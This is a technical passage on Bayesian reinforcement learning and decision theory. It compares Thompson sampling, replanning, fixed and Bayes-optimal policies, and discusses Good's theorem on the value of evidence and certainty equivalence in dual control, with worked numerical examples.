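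In the running example, the agent draws the good environment with probability 0.1 at each step and then tests the untried action. Otherwise it plays safe and draws again at the next step. Once it has tested, it knows the environment and acts correctly. At $T=9$ a test after $j$ safe steps leads to a total of $4.5-0.05j$, and never testing leads to 4.5. The prior-expected value is therefore

$$4.5-0.05\sum_{j=0}^{8}j\,(0.1)(0.9)^j\approx4.40.$$

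Staying safe and testing immediately are each worth 4.5 at this horizon, so Thompson sampling does worse than either. Its whole loss comes from testing late. It has a 10% chance of testing whether one step remains, when the result is useless, or a thousand remain, when it should test immediately. Thompson sampling first overtakes staying safe at $T=14$. At $T=20$ it earns about 10.21, compared with 10 for staying safe and 10.55 for testing immediately.

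The ordering is similar on Double-loop, a benchmark with changing states. Guez and colleagues obtained a total reward of 387.6 with a tree search that approximates the Bayes-optimal policy, compared with 377 for Bayesian DP, which samples a single model and follows its optimal action. They took the 377 from an earlier paper that gave no computing times, so the comparison may not be quite fair.

### Replanning in a bandit

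In the running example, the replanning policy never tests the untried action. Its estimate for that action is 0.1, below the safe action's reward of 0.5, and taking the safe action leaves the estimate unchanged. The policy therefore earns $0.5T$ at every horizon $T$, the same as the best fixed policy. At $T=20$ this is 0.55 below the optimum.

In any bandit, replanning earns at least as much in prior expectation as the fixed policy of always playing the prior-best arm. An *arm* is one of the available options, and the prior-best arm is the one with the highest mean reward under the prior.

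To prove it, let $\mu_a$ be the unknown mean reward of arm $a$, let $H_t$ be everything the agent has observed before step $t$, and let $a^*$ be the prior-best arm. A bandit has no changing state, so the posterior-mean model always recommends the arm with the highest posterior mean. The expected reward at step $t$ is then

$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_a\mathbb E[\mu_a\mid H_t]\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E\Big[\mathbb E[\mu_{a^*}\mid H_t]\Big]=\mathbb E[\mu_{a^*}].$$

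The inequality holds because the maximum over arms is at least as large as the entry for any particular arm. The equality holds because posterior means average to the prior mean, however the agent chose its earlier arms. Summing over the steps, with or without discounting, completes the proof, which doesn't require the arms to be independent. Since the best fixed policy in a bandit is to play $a^*$ every time, replanning also does at least as well as the best fixed policy.

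*Competing Bandits* (2017) proves the stronger result that the expected reward of replanning never falls from one step to the next, and that it rises whenever the agent has a positive chance of switching arms at the next step. A later paper with the same main title, *Competing Bandits* (2020), shows that the expected reward also never falls if the agent explores at random with a probability that does not increase over time.

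Replanning can still be far from optimal. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) studies two independent arms with mean rewards between 0 and 1, where arm 1 has the higher prior mean. The agent starts with arm 1, and the probability that it never tries arm 2 is at least the difference between the two prior means. The proof uses the gap between the agent's estimates, arm 1's minus arm 2's, at the time the agent switches or runs out of steps. On average, this gap equals its initial value, which is the difference between the prior means. The gap is at most 0 if the agent switches and at most 1 if it does not, so the probability of not switching must be at least the initial gap.

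For example, with prior means of 0.6 and 0.5, the agent has at least a 10% chance of never trying arm 2. In some of those cases arm 2 is better, and the agent loses reward at every step. If the priors have positive density everywhere between 0 and 1, the agent's average shortfall relative to one that knows the better arm grows in proportion to $T$.

### Why the proof fails when actions change the state

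The bandit proof can compare rewards one step at a time because every arm is available at every step, whatever the agent did before. In a general MDP, earlier actions affect the current state, so the agent may not be in the state where the original plan would have collected its reward.

If the agent knows the transition probabilities and only the rewards are uncertain, comparing whole plans repairs the proof. The posterior-mean model then gives the correct expected value of every fixed plan for the remaining steps. After each observation, the agent can still keep its previous plan, so it switches only to a plan that is at least as good under its current belief. By backward induction, replanning earns at least as much in expectation as the best fixed policy.

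*Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) analyses a related problem in linear-quadratic control, where the state evolves linearly and costs are quadratic. The agent knows the dynamics but cannot see the state exactly. A plan made in advance and a replanning policy use the same formula to turn an estimate of the state into an action, but the advance plan uses the average state calculated before the start, while the replanning policy uses the current estimate. The advance plan can affect only that average, so the spread of the state around it adds the same cost at every step whatever actions the plan contains.

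When the transitions are unknown, the repaired proof also fails, because the posterior-mean model can give plans the wrong values. In the example of the corridor with two doors, a replanning agent, like the prior-mean agent, mistakenly gives up a guaranteed reward of 0.1 to enter the corridor and earns nothing.

Correct information can even make a replanning agent worse off than an agent that ignores it. Suppose there is a 0.4 probability that only the first door opens, a 0.4 probability that only the second opens, and a 0.2 probability that neither opens. The sure reward is now 0.2. Before choosing, the agent sees a lamp that is lit only if neither door opens.

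Under the prior-mean model, entry is worth $0.4\times0.4=0.16$, so the prior-mean policy takes the sure reward of 0.2. A replanning agent that sees an unlit lamp correctly rules out the third case, and each door now opens with probability 0.5 in its model. But the model treats the two doors as independent, so entry appears to be worth $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, and the agent walks into a corridor that it cannot get through. It takes the sure reward only if the lamp is lit, so its prior-expected value is $0.2\times0.2=0.04$.

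To avoid this, an agent could find the best fixed policy under its current belief at each step and take that policy's first action. It would do at least as well as the best fixed policy under the prior, but would have to solve an NP-hard problem at every step.

### How large the gap can be

Steimle shows how much a policy can lose by ignoring past states, using an example with six states and two environments. The process starts in state 1, moves to state 2 in environment 1 or state 3 in environment 2, and then continues to state 4, the only state where the agent has a choice. Action 1 leads to a reward of 1 in environment 1, action 2 leads to the same reward in environment 2, and the wrong action earns nothing.

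An agent that remembers its route can identify its environment and always earns 1. A fixed policy depends only on the current state, so in state 4 it must choose the same action on both routes. Its expected reward is the prior probability of the environment where that action is correct, which is at best the larger of the two priors. The value of learning is therefore 0.5 when the environments are equally likely and 0.1 when one has a probability of 90%. With $n$ equally likely environments, each with its own route and correct action, the fixed policy's value falls to $1/n$.

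The agent gives up no reward to learn in this example, because it sees the decisive evidence whatever it does. The fixed policy earns less only because state 4 is the same whichever route the agent took to reach it. If the model had two versions of state 4, one for each route, a fixed policy would also earn 1.

*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models should learn to reconsider failed attempts at a problem. It supports this by proving a theorem with an exponential gap in reward between policies with and without memory. In the theorem's setting, an agent starts at the root of a binary tree and goes left or right at each of $d$ levels until it reaches one of $2^d$ leaves. One leaf, chosen uniformly at random, holds a reward of 1. From a wrong leaf the agent returns to the root and may try again, and the run ends when it finds the reward. An agent that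 remembers which leaves it has tried always finds the reward eventually and earns 1. According to the theorem, the best policy that depends only on the current state earns $2^{-d}$.

The theorem holds for a deterministic policy that doesn't depend on the time step, because such a policy goes to the same leaf on every attempt. It doesn't hold for fixed policies in general. With four leaves, a fixed policy that uses the time step can visit each leaf in turn, which takes 11 steps and earns 1. A fixed policy can also do better by randomising. The proof assumes that the probabilities of ever reaching the different leaves add up to 1, but an agent that returns to the root can reach several leaves in one run. Tossing a fair coin at every branch finds the reward within four attempts with probability $1-(3/4)^4\approx0.68$.

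The gap between a learning agent and a fixed policy becomes large again with a small change to the rules: the run continues after a success, and the agent collects 1 each time it reaches the right leaf. In 20 visits to four leaves, a fixed policy succeeds five times on average, because each visit has a one-in-four chance. A learning agent misses 1.5 times on average before it finds the right leaf, then returns to it every time, so it averages 18.5 successes. With more visits, the ratio of their totals approaches the number of leaves, which is exponential in the depth.

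The same qualification applies to one experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A small network must produce a rewarded triplet of tokens within 29 steps, and the rewarded triplet differs between training and testing. With standard training, the network memorised the training answers and failed the test, while with the Bayes-adaptive method it learned to move on to new triplets. But 29 steps are just enough to produce all 27 possible triplets in one fixed sequence, which would also have solved the task.

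On mathematical problems, the Bayes-adaptive method beat GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, by 1.9, 1.6 and 0.4 percentage points on three language models, in accuracy averaged over four benchmarks. These gains are far from exponential. One likely reason is that a language model's state already contains the text of its earlier attempts, so a policy that depends only on that state can respond to them even though it doesn't see the rewards.

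### The cost of an exact solution

Finding the best fixed policy is NP-hard, and finding the best learning policy is probably harder. Steimle proves that the second problem is PSPACE-hard, as Le Tallec had done earlier. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes every problem in NP and probably many others.

The proof resembles the one for fixed policies, with one environment for each clause of a logical formula and one stage for each variable, but now fair coin tosses set some of the variables, and the agent sets the others after seeing the earlier values. A run has cost 1 if its clause is still unsatisfied at the end. The agent can achieve an average cost of zero only if it has replies that satisfy every clause however the coins land. Deciding whether such replies exist is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.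 A list of these replies may need a separate entry for every history, whereas a fixed policy needs only one action for each state and time step.

The running example avoids this difficulty because a single test removes all uncertainty. With noisier evidence, the number of possible beliefs grows. *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin, 2026) gives the example of a deck with two kinds of cards, where two thirds of the cards are either kind 1 or kind 2. An agent that starts with a probability of 3/4 that the deck is mostly kind 2 raises it to 6/7 after drawing a card of kind 2, or lowers it to 3/5 after drawing one of kind 1. The number of possible beliefs grows without limit as the agent draws more cards, but draws of opposite kinds cancel out, so the agent only needs to track the difference between the two counts.

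When an agent tries to reach a target with no time limit, Raskin describes how to approximate the optimal value with finitely many beliefs. Moving 1% of the probability from one environment to another changes the best achievable chance of success by at most one percentage point, so the algorithm can round beliefs to a grid. It can also drop an environment once its probability is negligible. Since the true environment never changes, informative observations eventually make the probability of at least one alternative that low. If the hidden part of the state can keep changing, no algorithm can guarantee such an approximation.

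Even here, approximating the value is NP-hard with just two environments, and nobody knows whether any algorithm can always decide if the exact value reaches a given threshold.

In practice, only small problems can be solved exactly. Keshvari, Tuxbury and Lin (2026), in *Adaptive Sensing beyond Non-Adaptive Information Limits*, calculate optimal policies for sensors that choose each measurement based on the previous ones. They put the limit at about a million nodes on one processor thread, which allows six measurements with ten possible settings each.

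Merging histories with the same counts leaves fewer cases to evaluate. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* solves its Bellman equation over success and failure counts once, before training starts, and stores the policy as a table. It gives the number of beliefs as $N^{2B}$ for $N$ attempts spread over $B$ questions, or about 4.3 billion for 16 attempts and four questions. This is an overestimate, since only 735,471 combinations of counts add up to 16 or less. That number is manageable, but it grows quickly with more questions.

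### When approximate learners lose to fixed policies

For larger problems the agent has to approximate, and the loss from approximation can exceed the gain from learning. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* provides the clearest evidence, comparing its fixed policies with three algorithms whose policies depend on the history. MixTS is a form of Thompson sampling. QMDP chooses actions as if the agent will learn the true environment right after its next step, so it never gives up reward to gain information. POMCP searches a tree of simulated futures. The table gives average returns on environments set aside for testing, and a dash means that the algorithm did not finish within 900 minutes.

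| Problem | Fixed policy (coordinate ascent) | MixTS | QMDP | POMCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River swimming | 204 | 167 | 190 | 58 |
| Pest control | −361 | −1761 | – | – |
| Pest control, fewer models | −1067 | −2857 | – | – |
| Inventory | 323 | 327 | – | – |
| HIV treatment (thousands) | 42 | −1 | 40 | 30 |

The fixed policy does better on every problem except inventory, where MixTS is slightly ahead. MixTS has performance guarantees for long horizons but not short ones, and these runs lasted 50 steps, or 15 for HIV treatment. Like Thompson sampling in the running example, it may have given up reward to gain information that it had too little time to use. There was also little to gain from learning in river swimming, where an agent that knew the true environment would have averaged 210, only 6 more than the fixed policy.

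These results don't show that tree search is generally a poor method. The search algorithm of Guez and colleagues uses a central idea from POMCP, and it scored highest on all four of their standard test problems. In a maze task it scored 965, compared with 185 for an algorithm that replans with a bonus for rarely tried actions. Guez and colleagues found such bonuses difficult to set because the agent's early behaviour depends heavily on their exact form.

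Learning can still have substantial value in some problems. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* also proves that the shortfall of every fixed policy can grow in proportion to the horizon. This happens in the running example, where the shortfall is $0.05T-0.45$ for horizons $T$ of at least nine steps. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work in which Bayes-adaptive policies strictly outperform fixed ones on bandit-like problems.

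Learning has done better on problems small enough to solve exactly. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* used an adaptive policy in place of a rule that gives every question the same number of attempts. The trained language models became more accurate in all 42 comparisons, by 0.15 to 11.2 percentage points. However, the equal split may not be the best fixed allocation, and the policy maximises a measure of how varied the rewards are, which is only a stand-in for accuracy after training.

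## Conditions under which learning adds nothing

At nine steps, the agent in the running example earns the same on average whether it tests the untried action first or ignores all evidence. Such ties have several causes. To tell them apart, it helps to put four prior-expected values in order:

$$V_{b_0}(\text{prior-mean})\;\le\;V_{b_0}(\text{best fixed})\;\le\;V_{b_0}(\text{Bayes-optimal})\;\le\;\sum_m b_0(m)\max_\pi V_m(\pi).$$

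The last quantity is the average return of an agent that somebody tells the environment before the first step.

The prior-mean policy is a fixed policy, and it performs as well as the best fixed policy if planning in the averaged model loses no expected return.

The best learning policy cannot be worse than the best fixed policy, because a learning policy can ignore its observations. Ahmed and Salow make the same point about single decisions in *Don't Look Now*. An agent who can base an act on the answer to a question can also choose the same act for every answer. If the best fixed policy performs as well as the Bayes-optimal policy, the value of learning is zero.

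No policy outperforms an environment's optimal policy in that environment. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore matches an agent that knows the environment only if the Bayes-optimal policy is optimal in every environment with positive prior probability.

The table gives the four values for examples from the earlier sections.

| Example | Prior-mean | Best fixed | Bayes-optimal | Told the environment |
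|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two doors | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Steimle's two routes, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Running example, 5 steps | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| Running example, 20 steps | 10 | 10 | 10.55 | 11 |
| Survival | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Each gap can occur without the other two. In the two-door example, the only loss comes from planning in the averaged model. In Steimle's two-route example, it comes from forgetting which route was taken. In the running example with five steps, the agent would gain from being told which environment it is in, but not from finding out for itself, because it would give up more reward than the knowledge would bring. In the survival example, the agent finds out whether it can survive, but only after it has committed to the work.

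### Why updating alone changes nothing

Before an observation, the agent can work out what it will believe after each possible result. The average of these future beliefs, weighted by how likely each result is, equals its present belief. If $o$ is the observed reward and next state and $b'_o$ is the belief that follows, Bayes' rule gives

$$\sum_o P_b(o\mid s,a)\,b'_o(m)=\sum_o b(m)\,P_m(o\mid s,a)=b(m).$$

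In the running example, a test moves the probability of the good environment to 1 with probability 0.1 and to 0 with probability 0.9, so its average is still 0.1.

Suppose an agent will carry out the same plan whatever it observes. The plan's expected return is the average of its expected returns in the possible environments, weighted by the agent's beliefs. An observation may change this estimate greatly, but because the agent's future beliefs average to its present beliefs, the future estimates also average to the present estimate. Updating can therefore raise expected return only by changing an action.

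In the running example, a test gives an average gain of 0.05 at each later step. All of this gain comes from the 10% of cases in which the agent sees a reward of 1 and switches to the untried action.

On a graph of expected return against belief, each plan is a straight line, and the optimal value at any belief is the height of the highest line there. If the same line is highest at every belief that could follow an observation, the average of the optimal values at those beliefs equals the optimal value at the current belief, so the observation does not increase expected return. If no single line is highest at all of them, the average is greater.

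### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free evidence, used optimally, cannot lower expected value. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) describes the underlying problem as why an agent should collect free evidence rather than ignore it, and identifies a forerunner of Good's proof in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages he never published.

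Let $U(a,m)$ be the value of act $a$ in environment $m$, and let $P(e\mid m)$ be the probability that an experiment gives result $e$ there. An agent that acts without the experiment can expect

$$\max_a\sum_m b(m)\,U(a,m)=\max_a\sum_e\sum_m b(m)\,P(e\mid m)\,U(a,m),$$

because the probabilities of the results add up to 1. An agent that sees the result first can expect

$$\sum_e\max_a\sum_m b(m)\,P(e\mid m)\,U(a,m).$$

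The two expressions differ only in the order of the maximum over acts and the sum over results. The informed agent chooses the best act for each result separately. It could choose the uninformed agent's act every time, so it does at least as well. The values are equal exactly when the same act is best, or tied for best, after every possible result.

For example, suppose the agent in the running example has one step left and can first consult a free sensor that reports whether the environment is good. The sensor is right with probability 0.8 in either environment. A report of "good" raises the probability of the good environment from 10% to $0.08/(0.08+0.18)\approx31\%$, but the safe reward of 0.5 still exceeds the expected 0.31. The agent plays safe after either report, so the sensor is worth nothing. With an accuracy of 0.95, a report of "good" raises the probability to 68%, and the agent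 switches. Averaged over both reports, its expected reward is then $0.095+0.86\times0.5=0.525$, a gain of 0.025. The sensor has no value until its accuracy exceeds 90%.

### What the theorem assumes

The experiment must be free, and it must not change what the later acts are worth. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello is certain that a match is dry because he has already lit it to check, which used it up. Pruss (2026), in *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*, gives the example of a bet that a car has more than ten gallons of fuel. Starting the engine to read the gauge uses fuel and so makes the bet less favourable.

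To cover experiments as well as observations, Pruss introduces an intermediate option, performing the experiment without learning its result. Suppose this option does not change the value of any later act, and learning the result changes neither the result nor the value of each act given that result. Good's theorem then shows that performing the experiment and learning its result is at least as good as doing neither. Pruss doubts that the intermediate option always exists, because in some interpretations of quantum mechanics the observation produces the result.

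The test in the running example fails Pruss's first condition because taking the untried action lowers reward by 0.4 on average, even if the agent never sees that reward. Seeing the reward causes no further loss, and the theorem correctly implies that it cannot hurt, but the theorem does not settle whether the whole test is worthwhile.

The agent must also use the evidence well. Skyrms points out that the proof requires the agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. The replanning agent with the two doors and the lamp violates this requirement. Correct information lowered its average return from 0.2 to 0.04 because the model it used to judge its options gave them the wrong values.

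Ahmed and Salow question a less obvious assumption, that the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another. An observer looks at an unmarked clock whose hand can point in 60 directions, but can place the hand only to within one position. If the hand points to 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the observer gives the hand a 2/3 chance of being at an even number, pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is, and loses. At an even position, the observer bets on odd and loses too. An observer who looks therefore always loses 60 cents, while one who doesn't look considers odd and even equally likely and declines to bet. This happens because the evidence at 53 overlaps with the evidence at 52, and the observer cannot tell which it has received. An agent in an MDP observes its state exactly, and usually its reward too, so its possible observations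 do not overlap.

Other exceptions come from different theories of rational choice. Ahmed and Salow show that agents who dislike variation in their returns may prefer to avoid free evidence, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs. Skyrms adds an exception for evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false". But a Bayes-optimal agent in an MDP has a single prior, maximises expected return and updates correctly, and its observations do not alter the environment. Only the reward lost in gathering evidence can therefore make it prefer not to learn.

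### A checklist for ties

Learning has no value exactly when some fixed policy takes an optimal action at every state-belief pair it can reach. Such a policy attains the maximum in the Bellman equation at each of those pairs, so its value is Bayes-optimal. If a policy takes a worse action at a pair it reaches with positive probability, switching to a better action there would raise the prior-expected value. The table lists six ways to meet this criterion and the values that must be equal in each case.

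| Condition | Values that must be equal |
|---|---|
| The prior names one environment | All four |
| One fixed policy is optimal in every environment | Best fixed, Bayes-optimal, told the environment |
| No parameter recurs, and parameters are independent | Prior-mean, best fixed, Bayes-optimal |
| Only rewards are uncertain, and the agent never observes them | Prior-mean, best fixed, Bayes-optimal |
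| The best action is the same at every belief the policy can reach | Best fixed, Bayes-optimal |
| Every test costs at least as much as it returns | Best fixed, Bayes-optimal |

If the prior puts all its weight on one environment, Bayes' rule can never raise the weight of any other. The agent therefore faces a known MDP, which always has an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the time step. Learning can still help when the prior is nearly certain. In the running example, testing is worthwhile once the good environment's probability exceeds $1/(T+1)$, so an agent with 100 steps or more should test even if that probability is only 1%.

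Learning also adds nothing if one fixed policy is optimal in every environment the agent might be in, because no other policy can do better on average. Otherwise, an agent following the best fixed policy would gain from being told its environment, since that policy is suboptimal in at least one of them. Even when the condition holds, the prior-mean policy can be suboptimal. In the two-door example, taking the sure reward is optimal in both environments, but the prior-mean policy enters the corridor. The condition is not necessary for a tie. It fails in the running example, where the two environments require different actions, yet learning is worth 0.55 with 20 steps and nothing with five.

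The assumptions behind the factorization identity also make learning useless if they hold whatever the agent does. If no state-action pair can recur, the agent's observations concern only pairs it will never use again. If the parameters of different pairs are also independent, these observations carry no information about the pairs ahead, whose parameters keep their prior distribution. The Bellman equation then no longer depends on the agent's belief and reduces to that of the prior-mean model.

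A traveller passes through $T$ towns and eats once in each. A meal at a familiar kind of restaurant is worth 0.5, while one at an unfamiliar kind is worth 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. If the unfamiliar restaurants vary independently in quality, a good meal in one town is no evidence about the next. Trying one lowers the expected total by 0.4 and doesn't improve later choices, so the traveller should always choose the familiar kind. But if the unfamiliar restaurants all belong to one chain of uniform quality, this is the running example again, and a traveller with ten or more towns to visit should try the chain in the first town.

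Learning can help even when the prior-mean model gives the correct value for every fixed policy. The model does this in both versions of the traveller's problem, because only the rewards are uncertain, but learning has value when the restaurants form a chain.

Learning also adds nothing when the agent's observations carry no information about which environment it is in. This happens if the transition probabilities are the same in every environment and the agent never observes the uncertain rewards, because each observation then has the same probability in every environment. The likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule, so the belief never changes, and planning with rewards averaged over that belief is optimal. If the rewards are hidden in the running example, the best value is $0.5T$ for every horizon $T$.

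Suppose instead that the agent sees rewards only after a delay of $d$ steps. It tests once and plays safe while it waits, which leaves $T-1-d$ steps to use the result, so the break-even horizon rises from 9 to $9+d$. Learning can also help when rewards stay hidden, if the agent can infer them from something else, such as a state change that happens only in the good environment.

Learning also adds nothing when the agent receives informative observations but none of them changes the best action. A single reading from the 80% sensor is an example, because the agent plays safe whatever the result. The condition must hold at every belief that the agent can reach, not only after the next observation. Suppose the agent takes two independent readings from this sensor before its only step. Both are favourable with probability $0.1\times0.64+0.9\times0.04=0.1$, and the good environment then has a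 probability of 64%, so the agent should switch. Its expected reward is $0.064+0.9\times0.5=0.514$, which is 0.014 more than with one reading or none.

A test can provide useful information and still not be worth the reward it gives up. By the Bellman equation, a fixed policy is optimal if, at every state and belief it reaches, no informative action has a higher total value than the policy's own action. In the running example, staying safe is strictly better than testing first when fewer than nine steps remain. At exactly nine steps, both policies are optimal, even though testing identifies the environment with certainty and staying safe provides no information about it.

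A small change to the rewards can break a tie of this kind. If the untried action gave a reward of 0.1 instead of 0 in the bad environment, its expected reward would be 0.19, and testing it would reduce the expected reward for that step by only 0.31. With nine steps, testing would then increase the expected total reward by 0.09. But when the agent's observations carry no information, a small change to the rewards cannot make learning valuable.

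### When exploring adds nothing to passive updating

An agent can benefit from updating without exploring. On Steimle's two routes, the agent sees the decisive evidence whatever it does, so remembering it is worth 0.5 and exploring is worth nothing. In the running example with 20 steps, however, an agent that updates but never explores always takes the safe action and sees no informative evidence, so the whole value of 0.55 comes from exploring.

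Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, distinguish two kinds of policy. A "feedback" policy is passively adaptive, meaning it responds to the evidence it happens to receive. A "closed-loop" policy can be actively adaptive, because it also accounts for how its actions affect what it will learn.

In a bandit, exploration adds nothing if the agent sees the reward of every arm at every step, whichever arm it plays. Its actions then don't affect its later beliefs or options, so the best choice at each step is the arm with the highest posterior mean. The replanning policy always plays that arm, so it is Bayes-optimal.

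Once actions change the state, replanning can earn less than the Bayes-optimal policy even if there is nothing to explore. Suppose an agent can take 0.6 now and stop, or wait one step and then open one of two boxes. One box contains a reward of 1, and it is equally likely to be either. Before the second step, a light shows which box it is, whatever the agent has done. The replanning agent plans as if its belief will never change, so it values opening a box at 0.5 and takes the 0.6. The Bayes-optimal agent takes the light into account, so it waits and earns 1, which is 0.4 more.

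Passive updating is optimal only if the agent doesn't need to gather evidence or prepare for evidence that will arrive anyway. Control theorists have identified an important class of problems that meet both conditions.

### Certainty equivalence and the dual effect

In the early 1960s the control theorist Feldbaum observed that the controller of an uncertain process must both steer the process towards its target and probe it to find out how it behaves. He called this *dual control*. In *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Klenske and Hennig (2015) treat it as the same idea as Bayesian reinforcement learning.

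A controller that uses *certainty equivalence* replaces whatever it doesn't know with its current estimate and acts as if the estimate were correct. Klenske and Hennig describe the learning of such a controller as "purely passive". Their simplest example is a process

$$x_{k+1}=a\,x_k+b\,u_k+\text{noise},$$

in which the controller chooses the input $u_k$ to bring the state $x_k$ to zero, at a cost of $x_{k+1}^2+Uu_k^2$. The effect $b$ of the input is uncertain, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The certainty-equivalent input is

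$$u_{\text{CE}}=-\frac{a\mu x_k}{U+\mu^2},$$

while minimising the expected cost of the next step gives the "cautious" input

$$u_{\text{cautious}}=-\frac{a\mu x_k}{U+\sigma^2+\mu^2}.$$

Caution can prevent learning. Let $a$, $x_k$, $U$, $\mu$ and the noise variance all be 1, and let $\sigma^2$, the variance of $b$, be 8. The certainty-equivalent input is −0.5, and the resulting observation reduces the variance of $b$ to about 2.7. The cautious input is −0.1, and the variance falls only to about 7.4. As uncertainty about $b$ grows, the cautious controller applies smaller inputs and learns less, until it hardly acts at all. Control theorists call this the "turn-off phenomenon".

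The replanning policy resembles the cautious controller here because it averages the transition probabilities over the belief, and so accounts for the uncertainty about $b$. Replanning and certainty equivalence are the same when the unknown parameters are the transition probabilities, as in the finite MDPs of the earlier sections.

An input has a *dual effect* if it changes both the state and how accurately the controller will know it. Bar-Shalom and Tse examined systems with known linear dynamics, quadratic costs, a hidden state and sensors of any kind. Their theorem states that certainty equivalence is optimal for all cost weights if and only if the input has no dual effect of second order. This condition means that the covariance of the estimation error, given the observations, does not depend on past inputs.

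The condition is sufficient because the optimal future cost separates into two parts. One part is quadratic in the state and gives the same formula for the input as when the controller observes the state. The other depends only on the estimation errors. If the inputs cannot influence the errors, this second part is constant and does not affect the choice of input. Updating the estimate is still useful because the controller acts on the latest one, but there is no benefit to probing.

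*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) gives a small example of how the condition can fail. An agent expects to be at position 0 if it stays put and at position 2 if it moves, with a variance of 2 either way. If its sensor always has a noise variance of 1, a reading reduces the variance to 2/3 in both cases, so the choice has no dual effect. If the noise variance is instead $1+x^2$ at position $x$, the agent evaluates it at its expected position and gets 1 if it stays and 5 if it moves. A reading then leaves a variance of 2/3 after staying and 10/7 after moving, so the choice affects how much the agent learns even though the dynamics are still linear.

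### A controller that can probe but has no reason to

Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found an error in one direction of the 1974 theorem. Certainty equivalence holds whenever there is no dual effect, but it can also hold when there is one.

The original argument for the false direction was that the certainty-equivalent input depends on the cost of control, while the part of the future cost that comes from estimation errors does not. The certainty-equivalent input could therefore minimise this part for every cost of control only if the part did not depend on the input. This argument can fail when the estimated state is zero, because the certainty-equivalent input is then zero for every cost of control, and zero may also be the input that gives the most accurate estimates.

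Derpich and Yüksel's counterexample has this form. The state starts from a normal distribution with mean 0. The first sensor reading is always 0 and so carries no information, and the second shows only whether the state is positive or negative. The controller's estimate of the state is still zero when it chooses its first input, so the certainty-equivalent input is zero. Any other input would shift the state's mean away from zero, making its sign easier to predict and therefore less informative. The sign removes about 64% of the variance when the mean is zero, but only about 44% when the mean is one standard deviation away from zero. The input therefore has a dual effect, but zero is the best input for both control and learning.

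Derpich and Yüksel also prove certainty equivalence under a weaker condition. The average accuracy of the estimates must be the same across a set of policies that contains the optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one, but it can differ for other inputs. In one of their examples, a sensor is exact while the state stays within certain limits and noisy outside them. A very large input would push the state beyond the limits and make the estimates less accurate, but the optimal policy never does this. Similarly, the checklist for ties requires a fixed policy to be optimal only at the beliefs it can reach. A tie is still possible if some action that the agent has no reason to take would lead to a belief where it should act differently.

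### When the future cost does not depend on the input

Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, look for the absence of a dual effect in the future cost instead of in the estimates. They consider a controller that chooses an input $u$ and observes $y=\theta u+e$, where $\theta$ is an unknown constant and $e$ is noise with variance 1. If the belief about $\theta$ is normal with mean $m$ and variance $P$, the variance after the observation is

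$$P'=\frac{P}{1+Pu^2}.$$

An input of zero gives no information about $\theta$ and a large input gives a lot, so the 1974 condition fails at every belief with positive variance.

In each step of the Bellman recursion, the controller minimises the sum of its immediate cost and the expected future cost. Wang and colleagues assume that the certainty-equivalent input minimises the immediate cost. Their first theorem is that this input also minimises the sum if the expected future cost does not depend on the input. The proof is short because adding a constant to a function does not change which input minimises it. The more interesting question is which expected future costs do not depend on the input even when the input affects what the controller learns.

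Take a future cost of the form $J(m,P)=m^2+\lambda P$. An observation that lowers the variance by $\eta$ makes the new mean uncertain, and this raises the expected value of $m^2$ by exactly $\eta$. The expected future cost is therefore

$$m^2+\lambda P+(1-\lambda)\eta.$$

If $\lambda=1$, the input has no effect on this cost, because $m^2+P$ is the expected value of $\theta^2$ under the current belief, and updating doesn't change an expected value on average. If $\lambda>1$, information lowers the cost, so the controller has a reason to probe. If $\lambda<1$, information raises the cost.

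Wang and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. For sufficiently smooth future costs whose growth is limited, the input is irrelevant at every belief if and only if the future cost is the expected value of some function of $\theta$. Such a cost is linear in the belief, like a single straight line on the graph of expected return. An equivalent test is the heat equation from physics,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial P}=\frac12\,\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial m^2},$$

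which allows the condition to be checked without averaging over every possible observation.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the future cost is $-P$ and the certainty-equivalent input is zero, the expected future cost is $-P/(1+Pu^2)$. This depends on the input $u$ but is lowest at $u=0$. The same input therefore minimizes both parts of the cost, as in Derpich and Yüksel's counterexample, and certainty equivalence is again optimal.

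The result covers only a single Bellman step with a given future cost. Certainty equivalence is optimal throughout only if acting on the estimate is optimal at every step, with the future costs that the recursion produces. Wang and colleagues leave open whether this condition holds.

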